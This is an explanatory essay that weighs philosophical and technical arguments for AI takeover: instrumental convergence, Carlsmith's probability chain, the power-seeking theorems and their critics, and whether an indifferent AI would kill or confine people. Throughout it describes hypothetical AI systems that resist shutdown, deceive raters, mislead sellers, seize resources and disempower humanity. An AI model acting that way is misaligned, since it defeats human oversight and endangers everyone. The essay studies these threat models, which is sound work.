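# Is fear of an AI takeover a reasonable guide to policy?

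## What is feared, and what is the reasoning behind it?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain effectively all power over the world against people's will. The fear usually concerns superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking, from physics to persuasion. Several companies are trying to build such a system, and some of their own researchers warn that it could kill everyone. Many people who share the worry want governments to restrict or ban the technology. Whether governments should do so depends on how sound the reasoning behind the fear is and, if it is sound, which policies it supports.

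### The outcomes

An AI takeover would be a change in who holds power, whether or not anyone is harmed. Suppose AI systems ran the electricity grids, banks and weapons of every large country. If they ignored an order to shut down and nobody could enforce it, they would have taken over.

Disempowerment means that people permanently lose the ability to decide their own future, whether or not they survive. They might live in comfort and still hold elections, while AI systems carry out only the decisions that suit the systems. In confinement, people survive, but an AI they cannot remove holds, watches or limits them. They might live in towns where they have food and medicine but may not leave or own a computer. Extinction means that every human dies, for example because an AI releases an engineered virus.

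Humans could lose control of their future to many AI systems competing with one another, not only to a single one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which have no say in what happens to them even though no one person or institution rules the world.

The broader term "existential catastrophe" covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The disempowerment of humanity could therefore count even if nobody died and people lived comfortably, while a plague that killed nine people in ten would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

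### From Turing to Coxon

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, told an audience in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a superior successor, which could do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the worry much of its modern form, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide readership.

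In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. They wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

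On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, without calling it fake. He argued that researchers see the hazard but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (giving an AI the goals its makers intend), publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

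Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. A nearly identical resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Within about two days, the US senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. But a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

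### Feeling, judgement and law

People use the word "fear" for a feeling, a judgement that something is dangerous, and a reason for making laws. Any of these can occur without the others.

Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, writes that such posts leave the public "feeling unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". That feeling can spread without any new evidence. Lichtenberg explains this using the "availability cascade" described by the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which people repeat a claim, the repetition makes it seem more plausible, and so more people repeat it. True warnings can spread this way as readily as false ones. Coxon also had a readier audience than Leike. By September 2026 Americans had turned against the data centres that AI runs on, and 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. The level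 of alarm is therefore poor evidence that the danger is either large or small.

Hubinger's 10% is a judgement of danger, which can be true or false and can be held calmly. The Next Web stresses that the figure is his personal estimate, not a company forecast, that nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event, and that plenty of serious researchers put it far lower, some at effectively zero. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. Axios replies that dozens of people inside the companies have sounded increasingly worried in private for months. That is some evidence of sincerity, but neither sincerity nor a commercial motive does much to show whether the judgement is correct.

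Even if the danger is real, the state should compel people to act, or to stop, only if the law would reduce the danger and would not do more harm than it prevents. Forlini complained that Coxon never said what anyone should do. Even the people closest to the danger can agree about it and respond differently. Coxon left the industry altogether, while Hubinger, who thinks Coxon is right about the risk, stayed to work on the problem. Carlsmith's 2021 report ends with a probability and leaves what to do about it as "a further question".

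### Two claims about goals

The reasoning starts from two claims about intelligent agents that Bostrom named and defended. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. You therefore can't infer what a system is trying to do from how intelligent it is. Bostrom's examples are an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates digits of pi forever.

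Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. Someone can therefore accept the thesis and still believe that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them, as long as full rationality requires more than that skill. Bostrom also allows exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible in principle, not about which goals real AI systems will have.

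Instrumental convergence is the claim that survival, resources and power help with most goals, so agents with different goals will tend to seek them. An AI whose only goal is to count sand, for example, has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though it places no value on its own existence, because it cannot count sand when it is off. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because if someone reprogrammed it to count shells, it would stop counting sand. More computers and money would let it count faster and check its results.

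The argument does not depend on AI being malicious. In Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as a model. Deep Blue works out where each move might lead and picks the moves most likely to end in checkmate. In that sense it aims at checkmate, without desiring it as a person desires food. Karnofsky then imagines an assistant with a web browser and some access to a bank account, whose user asks for a great television at a great price. If the assistant selects whatever works, it might email sellers, mislead them, or exploit a flaw in a shop's website.

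### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who was working at Open Philanthropy at the time, turned these ideas into an argument with explicit steps. The argument from power-seeking, as philosophers now call it, is that misaligned AIs (those whose goals differ from what their makers or users intended) will seek power because it serves their goals, and will disempower humanity in doing so. The short labels below come from Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critic who disputes the case for the power-seeking step. By 2070, on Carlsmith's argument:

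1. Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve.
2. Incentives: people have strong reasons to build such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build versions that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
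4. Power-seeking: some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith deliberately set the threshold for this argument below superintelligence, because a system that is superhuman in only a few fields could still be dangerous.

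Each premise is conditional on all the ones before it. The 40% that Carlsmith gives to disempowerment, for instance, is not his estimate of the chance that AI disempowers humanity. It applies only to a world in which such systems exist, people have strong reasons to build them, alignment has turned out to be hard, and misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Because the figures are conditional, multiplying them gives the probability that the whole chain holds:

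P(all six) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(6, given 1 to 5)

| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 figure, given the earlier premises | Chance that the chain holds this far |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%.

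Alignment difficulty and disempowerment, at 40% each, lower the total most. One reason to expect alignment to be hard is the way developers train AI. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes a simplified case in which a system answers questions, a human rater marks the answers, and training makes well-marked behaviour more likely. Raters are sometimes wrong, so a system that says whatever the rater will believe scores as well as an honest one when the rater is right and better when the rater is wrong. Over many rounds, training favours pleasing the rater, although nobody intended that. Karnofsky assumes for simplicity that developers take no specific measures against the problem. Carlsmith does not assume this, which partly explains why his figure is below one half. He expects testing to expose many faults before release, and he regards successful deception by an AI as a fairly specific behaviour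 that developers will be looking for.

He is unsure that AI systems that did a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity. That is roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, but far short of the loss of all human power. Governments and companies would have time to react, at least if AI improved gradually. He is far surer, at 95%, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, though he admits he has thought little about that premise. The remaining 5% allows for the AI systems making a good future by themselves.

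With the other figures unchanged, someone who doubles the probability that alignment is hard, to 80%, gets 10.3%. Someone certain that the systems will exist by 2070 changes only the initial 65%, to 100%, and gets 7.9%. Someone who changes only the probability of disempowerment, to 10%, because they think people would almost always regain control, gets 1.3%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He reports that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

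He also describes ways the method can mislead. People hesitate to put any single step close to 100%, so an argument cut into more steps tends to yield a lower number. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. As a check he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but he was by then so used to the six-step version that the agreement is weak evidence. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes that a power-seeking AI could cause even if one of the premises were false, for example if someone built it out of curiosity and without any strong incentive. For that reason he would add a percentage point or two. He warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with are his friends and colleagues, who are far more worried about it than the average person.

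In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without new figures for the separate premises. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building destroys the entire future of the human species. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and does not depend on the six premises, so only the 2022 note directly revises the original 5%.

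## Would an AI with goals unlike ours seek power over everyone?

Thorstad points out that two of Carlsmith's premises, that alignment is hard and that misaligned systems will seek power, rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with nearly every goal. If that is true, developers will struggle to find a useful goal that gives an AI no reason to want power, and an AI with goals its developers didn't intend will probably want it too. Philosophers disagree about how much of this has been shown.

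### The case from Omohundro and Bostrom

In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these "basic drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom, who quotes that definition, thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, because they want to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. An AI could likewise protect its own existence because doing so would help it achieve its other goals.

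An AI with a modest goal may still have reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that has the goal of making 32 paperclips and maximises expected utility, meaning that it picks whichever action has the best outcomes on average, weighted by their probability. After making the paperclips, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the AI has a reason to continue as long as using the resources has no downside for it and it has no better use for them. Similarly, an AI that cared only about what happens on one planet could use material from elsewhere to build ever stronger defences around it.

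Bostrom attaches conditions to the argument that popular versions often omit. An AI may gain too little from expansion to justify it if it cannot easily gather resources or turn them into something useful. The same may be true if it has rivals of similar strength, especially if they had a head start. An agent might even deliberately change its own final goal. For example, if others would not trust it to keep a bargain, it could adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let them verify the change. Still, he warns against trusting an AI because it behaves well while cooperation serves its goal. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would stop cooperating if it came to expect that it could calculate more with humans extinct.

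Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit in California, make the boldest version of the case. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AIs to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel. In their view, a superintelligence built with current methods would probably care about many strange things, and keeping humans alive, free and happy would not be the best way to achieve any of them. Such an AI would want resources and would want to stop people from building a second superintelligence that might demand a share. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these aims serve "almost" any goal because they allow that an AI could care deeply about humans.

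### Why most people don't rob banks

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence has an inference inside it. He writes that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates the parts and adds a stronger claim, which he thinks the argument for a takeover needs:

- Goal realisation: power would help agents to achieve many different goals.
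- Goal pursuit: many different agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: many different agents would be likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its own.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, so goal realisation is true of money in his case. He also pursues money, in that he hopes his employer will pay him every month. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To get from goal realisation to catastrophic goal pursuit, someone has to show that an AI would care so little about everything else that it would accept disempowering humanity to gain power.

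Gaining power takes time, which matters even to an agent with no scruples. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow remarks that being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but that he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Pausing to accumulate resources would delay the milk.

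One objection to the bank example is that Thorstad has human values, and a misaligned AI might not. He answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that it outweighed everything else.

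Thorstad doubts that training would produce anything that extreme. He considers a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad grants that this could happen if programmers had to write the goal as a bare formula. But language models learn from an enormous range of human writing and show a good deal of moral understanding. When he gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, the same goal and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and explained that its aim was to save lives without causing needless harm. He makes a similar point about an experiment in which a simple agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys for their own sake, since any current language model can explain why that is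 a mistake.

This is good evidence that a superintelligence would understand what people meant, but much weaker evidence about what it would do. A model has nothing to gain from answering a question about tumours wrongly, and a system that planned to deceive people would also answer it correctly. Bostrom's case also doesn't assume that the AI misunderstands anyone. But Thorstad has shown that the classic stories of a wish granted too literally are a poor guide to systems built this way, so anyone who expects extreme misalignment needs to explain how else it would arise.

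### Counting rewards

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents would tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which Thorstad restates and criticises. In their model, an agent moves between states, like rooms in a building, and receives a reward that depends on its current state. One of these states is shutdown, which the agent can never leave.

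A small case shows how the proof works. An agent can either accept shutdown and end in state S, or stay on and go to state A or state B, where it remains. We assign three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, to the three states in every possible way.

| Reward in S (shutdown) | Reward in A | Reward in B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
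| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Shutdown is best in two of the six cases, or a third. Any three distinct rewards would give the same fraction. If staying on gave access to nine end states, shutdown would be best in only a tenth of the assignments.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position, roughly, as the reward an agent could expect from then on if it acted as well as possible, averaged over the rewards it might have. In the small example, an agent in shutdown gets the reward at S, which averages 2. An agent that stays on gets the better of the rewards at A and B, which is 3 in four of the six cases and 2 in the others, for an average of about 2.67. Staying on therefore gives the agent more power by this definition.

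The general theorem compares sets of possible futures rather than single states. Suppose the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of the full set available after another. Then, whatever the initial rewards, at least as many ways of reshuffling them among the states favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues infer that agents of the kind they model would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. They also conjecture, without proof, that agents that care enough about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, which is the claim that bears on a takeover.

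### Dreamland

Thorstad has three objections. One is that avoiding shutdown is different from trying to control humanity. If an AI were already trying to disempower people, the theorem might help explain why they could not simply switch it off, but it gives no reason to think that the AI would try to disempower them in the first place. "Power" in the theorem means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An AI that wanted to save the whales or benefit humanity would seek power in this sense.

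Another objection is that the danger, as the theorem describes it, would be easy to remove. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has four states in the small case above, and A and B are still the only states outside it. The highest reward is then equally likely to fall on any of six states, four of them in Dreamland, so entering Dreamland is best in two thirds of the assignments. The reasoning used to predict that an AI would resist shutdown therefore also implies that it would enter Dreamland, where it would be harmless.

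A defender of the theorem can accept this, but then engineers could deal with the threat by teaching their AI about Dreamland. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that one way of counting sheep is much like another, and would treat all of Dreamland as a single dull outcome. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with that response, but it means that the count depends on how finely someone chooses to divide up the world. We can then learn little about real agents from the fact that shutdown is a single state in the model. The objection seems decisive against using the count as evidence of what an AI would do. It weakens Bostrom's argument much less, because that argument concerns what an agent could do with resources and never counts states.

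Thorstad's remaining objection is that reshuffled rewards belong to imaginary agents. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, helping her comes out best in only a quarter of the possible reshufflings. The longer list does not make him any more likely to commit a crime, because his values were not drawn at random. An AI's values are not drawn at random either, since people choose its training. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), objected that such theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, and so show at most that designers should use some judgement. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticises writers on the orthogonality thesis for establishing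 that a hostile AI is possible and then treating it as likely.

People who fear a takeover need only believe that training is so unreliable that AIs often end up with goals far from the ones developers intended, even if those goals aren't literally random. But this is a claim about engineering, and no theorem about reshuffled rewards can support it.

### What an agent with random desires would choose

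Even if an AI's desires were random, it might not seek power. Gallow grants the randomness for the sake of argument and imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown. He assigns probabilities to her possible desires so that no outcome is favoured over any other. He then proves that, in a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This holds even if one act would keep her alive or make her rich and the other would not.

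With more options, or a series of decisions, some biases do appear. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain result might suit her desires extremely well or extremely badly, while an act with many possible results tends to average out, so it is less often the best option. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration, her chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Sia also tends to keep her present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and to prefer choices that lead to further choices. If she can either take today's prize and end the game or wait for tomorrow's, she will probably wait, because her favourite is probably among the many prizes still to come.

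That preference for further choices can lead Sia to risk death, so it isn't a survival instinct. In Gallow's example, she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more decisions, so a Sia with random desires will probably pull the trigger. Gallow concludes that the biases he found give at best weak support to the view that a superintelligence would cause an existential catastrophe.

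A commenter on Gallow's draft raised a strong objection. Suppose an agent has a million steps in which to alter the world by small amounts, and could spend the first on technology that makes every later alteration ten times as large. Given any two complete plans, one that begins with the technology and one that doesn't, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either. Yet nearly all the plans that turn out to be best for some agent might begin with the technology. (Similarly, any two lottery tickets have the same chance of winning, but if 99 in 100 are red, the winner will probably be red.) Gallow answered that Sia would have a bias towards power-seeking plans, because there are more of them, and a bias against them, because they leave more to chance. He did not know which bias would be stronger. The commenter then suggested that in a predictable world with a fixed number of actions, neither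 bias would operate, but larger alterations would still be an advantage. The commenter seems right about this, because an equal chance between any two complete plans does not settle which first step a random agent would take.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He says that an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose that one position allows an agent to do everything another position allows, and more. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the position with the wider range, since it never does worse there and sometimes does better. If the range is wider in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept some risk to get it. Survival usually fits this description,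 because a living agent can normally bring about whatever its death would bring about by doing nothing. The safe option in Gallow's roulette game does not fit, because it rules out the later rounds.

Few real choices are that simple. Most actions open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that in such cases we can't always say which option a random agent would be more likely to take. His proof works for three or more outcomes. Suppose there are four, and an agent can either rule out one of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one of its choice to a probability of one half, leaving the others at one sixth each.

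| Agent | Value of ruling one outcome out | Value of raising one outcome to one half |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Which option gives an agent more power depends on its goals, which nobody knows.

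This uncertainty shrinks as the amount of power an AI could gain grows. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, and no expected-utility maximiser could do better than that, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive. Tarsney infers that an AI with a good chance of getting it would be tempted, unless it expected a very good result without it or expected to lose a lot by trying. He thinks instrumental convergence predicts little in a world of many competing powers, much like the present one, because an AI there could not get close to absolute power and would run serious risks by trying to gain more. So the theory is most informative about a system far stronger than everything around it, which is also the case that worries people most.

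Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends ordering pizza would all accept whatever toppings any of them suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way. He also says he has not argued that real AI systems will have random goals, or that alignment is hard. Developers might, for instance, manage to give an AI a settled aversion to seeking power.

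### Would an AI pursue goals that hard?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that intelligence brings no wish to dominate. In his view humans have that wish because they evolved as a social species whose members competed for rank, and an AI has no such history. He also points out that the people who most want power are seldom the most intelligent.

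LeCun is probably right about urges, and his point is a good answer to anyone who imagines an AI with the temperament of a dictator. But Bostrom's argument does not require the AI to want to dominate anyone. An AI might take control of a power station only because it needs electricity. To answer that argument, LeCun has to show that engineers can reliably limit what an AI will do to achieve its goals. He expects that they can, but whether they can depends on how hard alignment is.

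Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, makes a more damaging criticism in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Gallow's and Tarsney's results are about agents that maximise expected utility, such as Bostrom's paperclip-maker, and Grace doubts that useful AI systems will be much like that. A thermostat that keeps a room at 68 degrees is, in a sense, pursuing a goal. A smarter one might open and close the windows. A true maximiser would upgrade the house, pay for research into heating and perhaps build a mining empire to control the temperature. Grace sees a large range of systems between these extremes, which she calls "weak pseudo-agents". They reliably push towards a result in familiar conditions but do not search for every possible way to achieve it. A household robot that ran on an enormous list of "if this, then do that" rules could keep a house tidy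 for years without having a reason to improve itself or resist its owner.

If maximisers tend to cause damage whenever their instructions are slightly wrong, customers might well prefer less single-minded systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success by unexpected methods. An AI with short-term goals would also have less reason to seek power, just as someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them has no reason to start saving money for better chess lessons. Humans rarely plan a century ahead, so companies have little incentive to train an AI that does.

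Grace also questions whether small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, because the future could go badly wrong if an AI's goals left out just one of them, such as our dislike of boredom. Grace replies that a human face would also look wrong without a nose, yet image generators almost never leave the nose out. A system that has learned from many examples generally avoids the kind of mistake a child makes when drawing from memory. She sees an important exception if training produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, because its real values could be almost anything.

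Events since 2022 have weakened part of Grace's case. In one of the futures she sketched, companies mostly wanted tools that turn an input into an output, like the image generator DALL-E. Since then, developers have worked hard on AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Tarsney expects more of this, because a system that can carry out a complicated plan can replace a worker. But an agent that spends a day fixing software is still not a maximiser that would seize the world's computers to fix it better. Grace's central point stands: we cannot tell from first principles whether the pressures towards goal-directed AI are strong enough to produce the degree of goal-directedness that a catastrophe requires.

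### Would a superintelligence question its goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, think that the argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. They accept that a superintelligence might escape human control, where "intelligence" covers practically every kind of thinking. They also accept the orthogonality thesis, where "intelligence" means only skill at finding means to a given end. But a being that outdoes humans in every kind of thinking would also be better at thinking about which goals are worth having, and people sometimes change their goals when they think about this. So the two claims, each true in its own sense of "intelligence", cannot be combined to make the argument.

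Müller and Cannon argue that skill at finding means is not enough to make an AI dangerous. A chess program has a lot of that skill and threatens nobody, because its calculations cover only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the world outside the game and notice, for example, that it needs electricity or that its opponent can be bribed. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. According to those who fear AI, it could work out that robbing a bank would pay for a bribe, but could never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find that limit arbitrary, because they see no reason why a system that can think beyond the board couldn't also question its goal.

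Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, agrees in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals. But he argues that it would have to judge whether another goal was better by the only standard it has, which is the goal it already holds. An AI that wants paperclips and is considering whether to protect ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips. Usually the answer is to keep wanting paperclips. But the AI would change its goal if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it switched to protecting ecosystems, and promised to make a huge number of paperclips if it did.

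Häggström answers the claim that the Go program could not reach certain thoughts by distinguishing between considering a statement and accepting it. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is too intelligent to believe it. It can also consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it will conclude that killing everyone is not bad in itself. If "bad" means "causes suffering", it may agree that killing everyone is bad and carry on anyway, because it does not care about suffering.

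Häggström argues that Müller and Cannon's hope depends on three conditions: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that discovers them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström doubts that they all hold but does not rule it out, and he admits that part of his defence is circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a fixed final goal. Even if all three hold, people might not be safe, since the true morality might favour replacing humans with something capable of more happiness. He concludes that the possibility that all three hold lowers the risk without removing it. Müller and Cannon say that they could be wrong, and that with so much at stake the question deserves more work.

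Häggström has the stronger position on agents with one fixed, explicit goal. He has less to say about an AI that, like people, has many half-formed aims and no settled way of ranking them. He treats human uncertainty about what to want as a kind of confusion that a superintelligence would lack. But language models learn from what humans write and might share that confusion. If they do, reflection could change what they pursue, for better or worse.

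### How much is left

Thorstad asks for evidence that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree, but Carlsmith's premise requires only that some misaligned systems do so. In a world with many capable AI systems, a few power-seekers could matter more than how most systems behave. Suppose that developers train 100 powerful systems, and that each independently has a 1% chance of being a determined power-seeker. The chance that at least one is a determined power-seeker is then about 63%. Tarsney argues that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will have power-seeking tendencies would be "more than enough to worry about".

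The arithmetic may not hold, because the systems in use might be copies of a few models, whose goals would go wrong together or not at all. A lone power-seeker would also have to overcome people and 99 other systems that might help stop it. If fewer systems seek power, each must be more capable for a takeover to succeed, so the weaker claim about motives requires a stronger claim about ability. The weaker claim still needs evidence for the 1%, so it only partly meets Thorstad's demand.

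The claim that almost any goal would lead a superintelligence to take over the world does not hold up against these objections. Nobody has proved it, and the theorem that seemed to come closest depends on how one counts. A conditional claim is still sound. An AI has a strong reason to take nearly absolute power if it pursues some long-term goal single-mindedly, gives little weight to what people want, and has a good chance of succeeding with little to lose by trying. This holds whatever the goal is and requires no malice. Whether developers will ever build such a system depends on what training produces.

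## Would an AI in control kill people, confine them or leave them alone?

If someone builds such an AI and it takes over, what it does with eight billion people depends mainly on whether it cares about them at all and how much it would give up for them. The argument from power-seeking doesn't settle this, because it explains only why the AI would want people to lose control.

### If the AI does not care at all

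In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people and to every other creature that can feel. He thinks it would kill everyone and would have more than one sufficient reason to do so.

One reason an AI might kill people is that living things contain energy. Soares recalls calculating years earlier that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight there for a day. The AI could use that energy to think faster or to launch spacecraft sooner. An early start matters to an AI that wants as many resources as possible, because the expansion of the universe keeps moving distant galaxies out of reach.

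Soares argues that an indifferent AI would take the biosphere's energy as well as the Sun's, as long as it got more energy out than it put in. The small amount of energy in living things compared with the Sun would therefore not be a reason to leave Earth alone. The AI could also kill people indirectly by building a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, which would cause Earth to freeze.

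An AI that built a shell around the Sun to collect its light would lose very little energy by leaving a gap for Earth. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) estimates that Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault would never miss $77, but that is no reason to expect him to send it to you, and an AI would likewise have to want to spare the sunlight. Yudkowsky is answering only the claim that people will be safe because the solar system is large. He accepts that an AI that wanted to save people could do so with few of its resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

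Working for the AI might not be enough for people to keep their sunlight. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. If each country makes 30 of each for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours. But this only shows that trading beats not trading, and Freedonia might do better still by seizing Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay, and many were sent to glue factories. Similarly, an AI might gain more from covering a field with solar panels than from the work of the people the field could feed.

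An AI could also make Earth uninhabitable without aiming to. If its factories and power plants kept multiplying rapidly, they could wreck the climate or even boil the oceans. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher who disputes much of Soares's argument, finds this far more plausible than an AI killing people by building a Dyson sphere around the sun. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that when an AI uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

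### Killing or guarding

Soares's other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. Humanity alone might not threaten the AI, but a second superintelligence could. The AI could stop people from building one either by killing them or by confining them under permanent watch.

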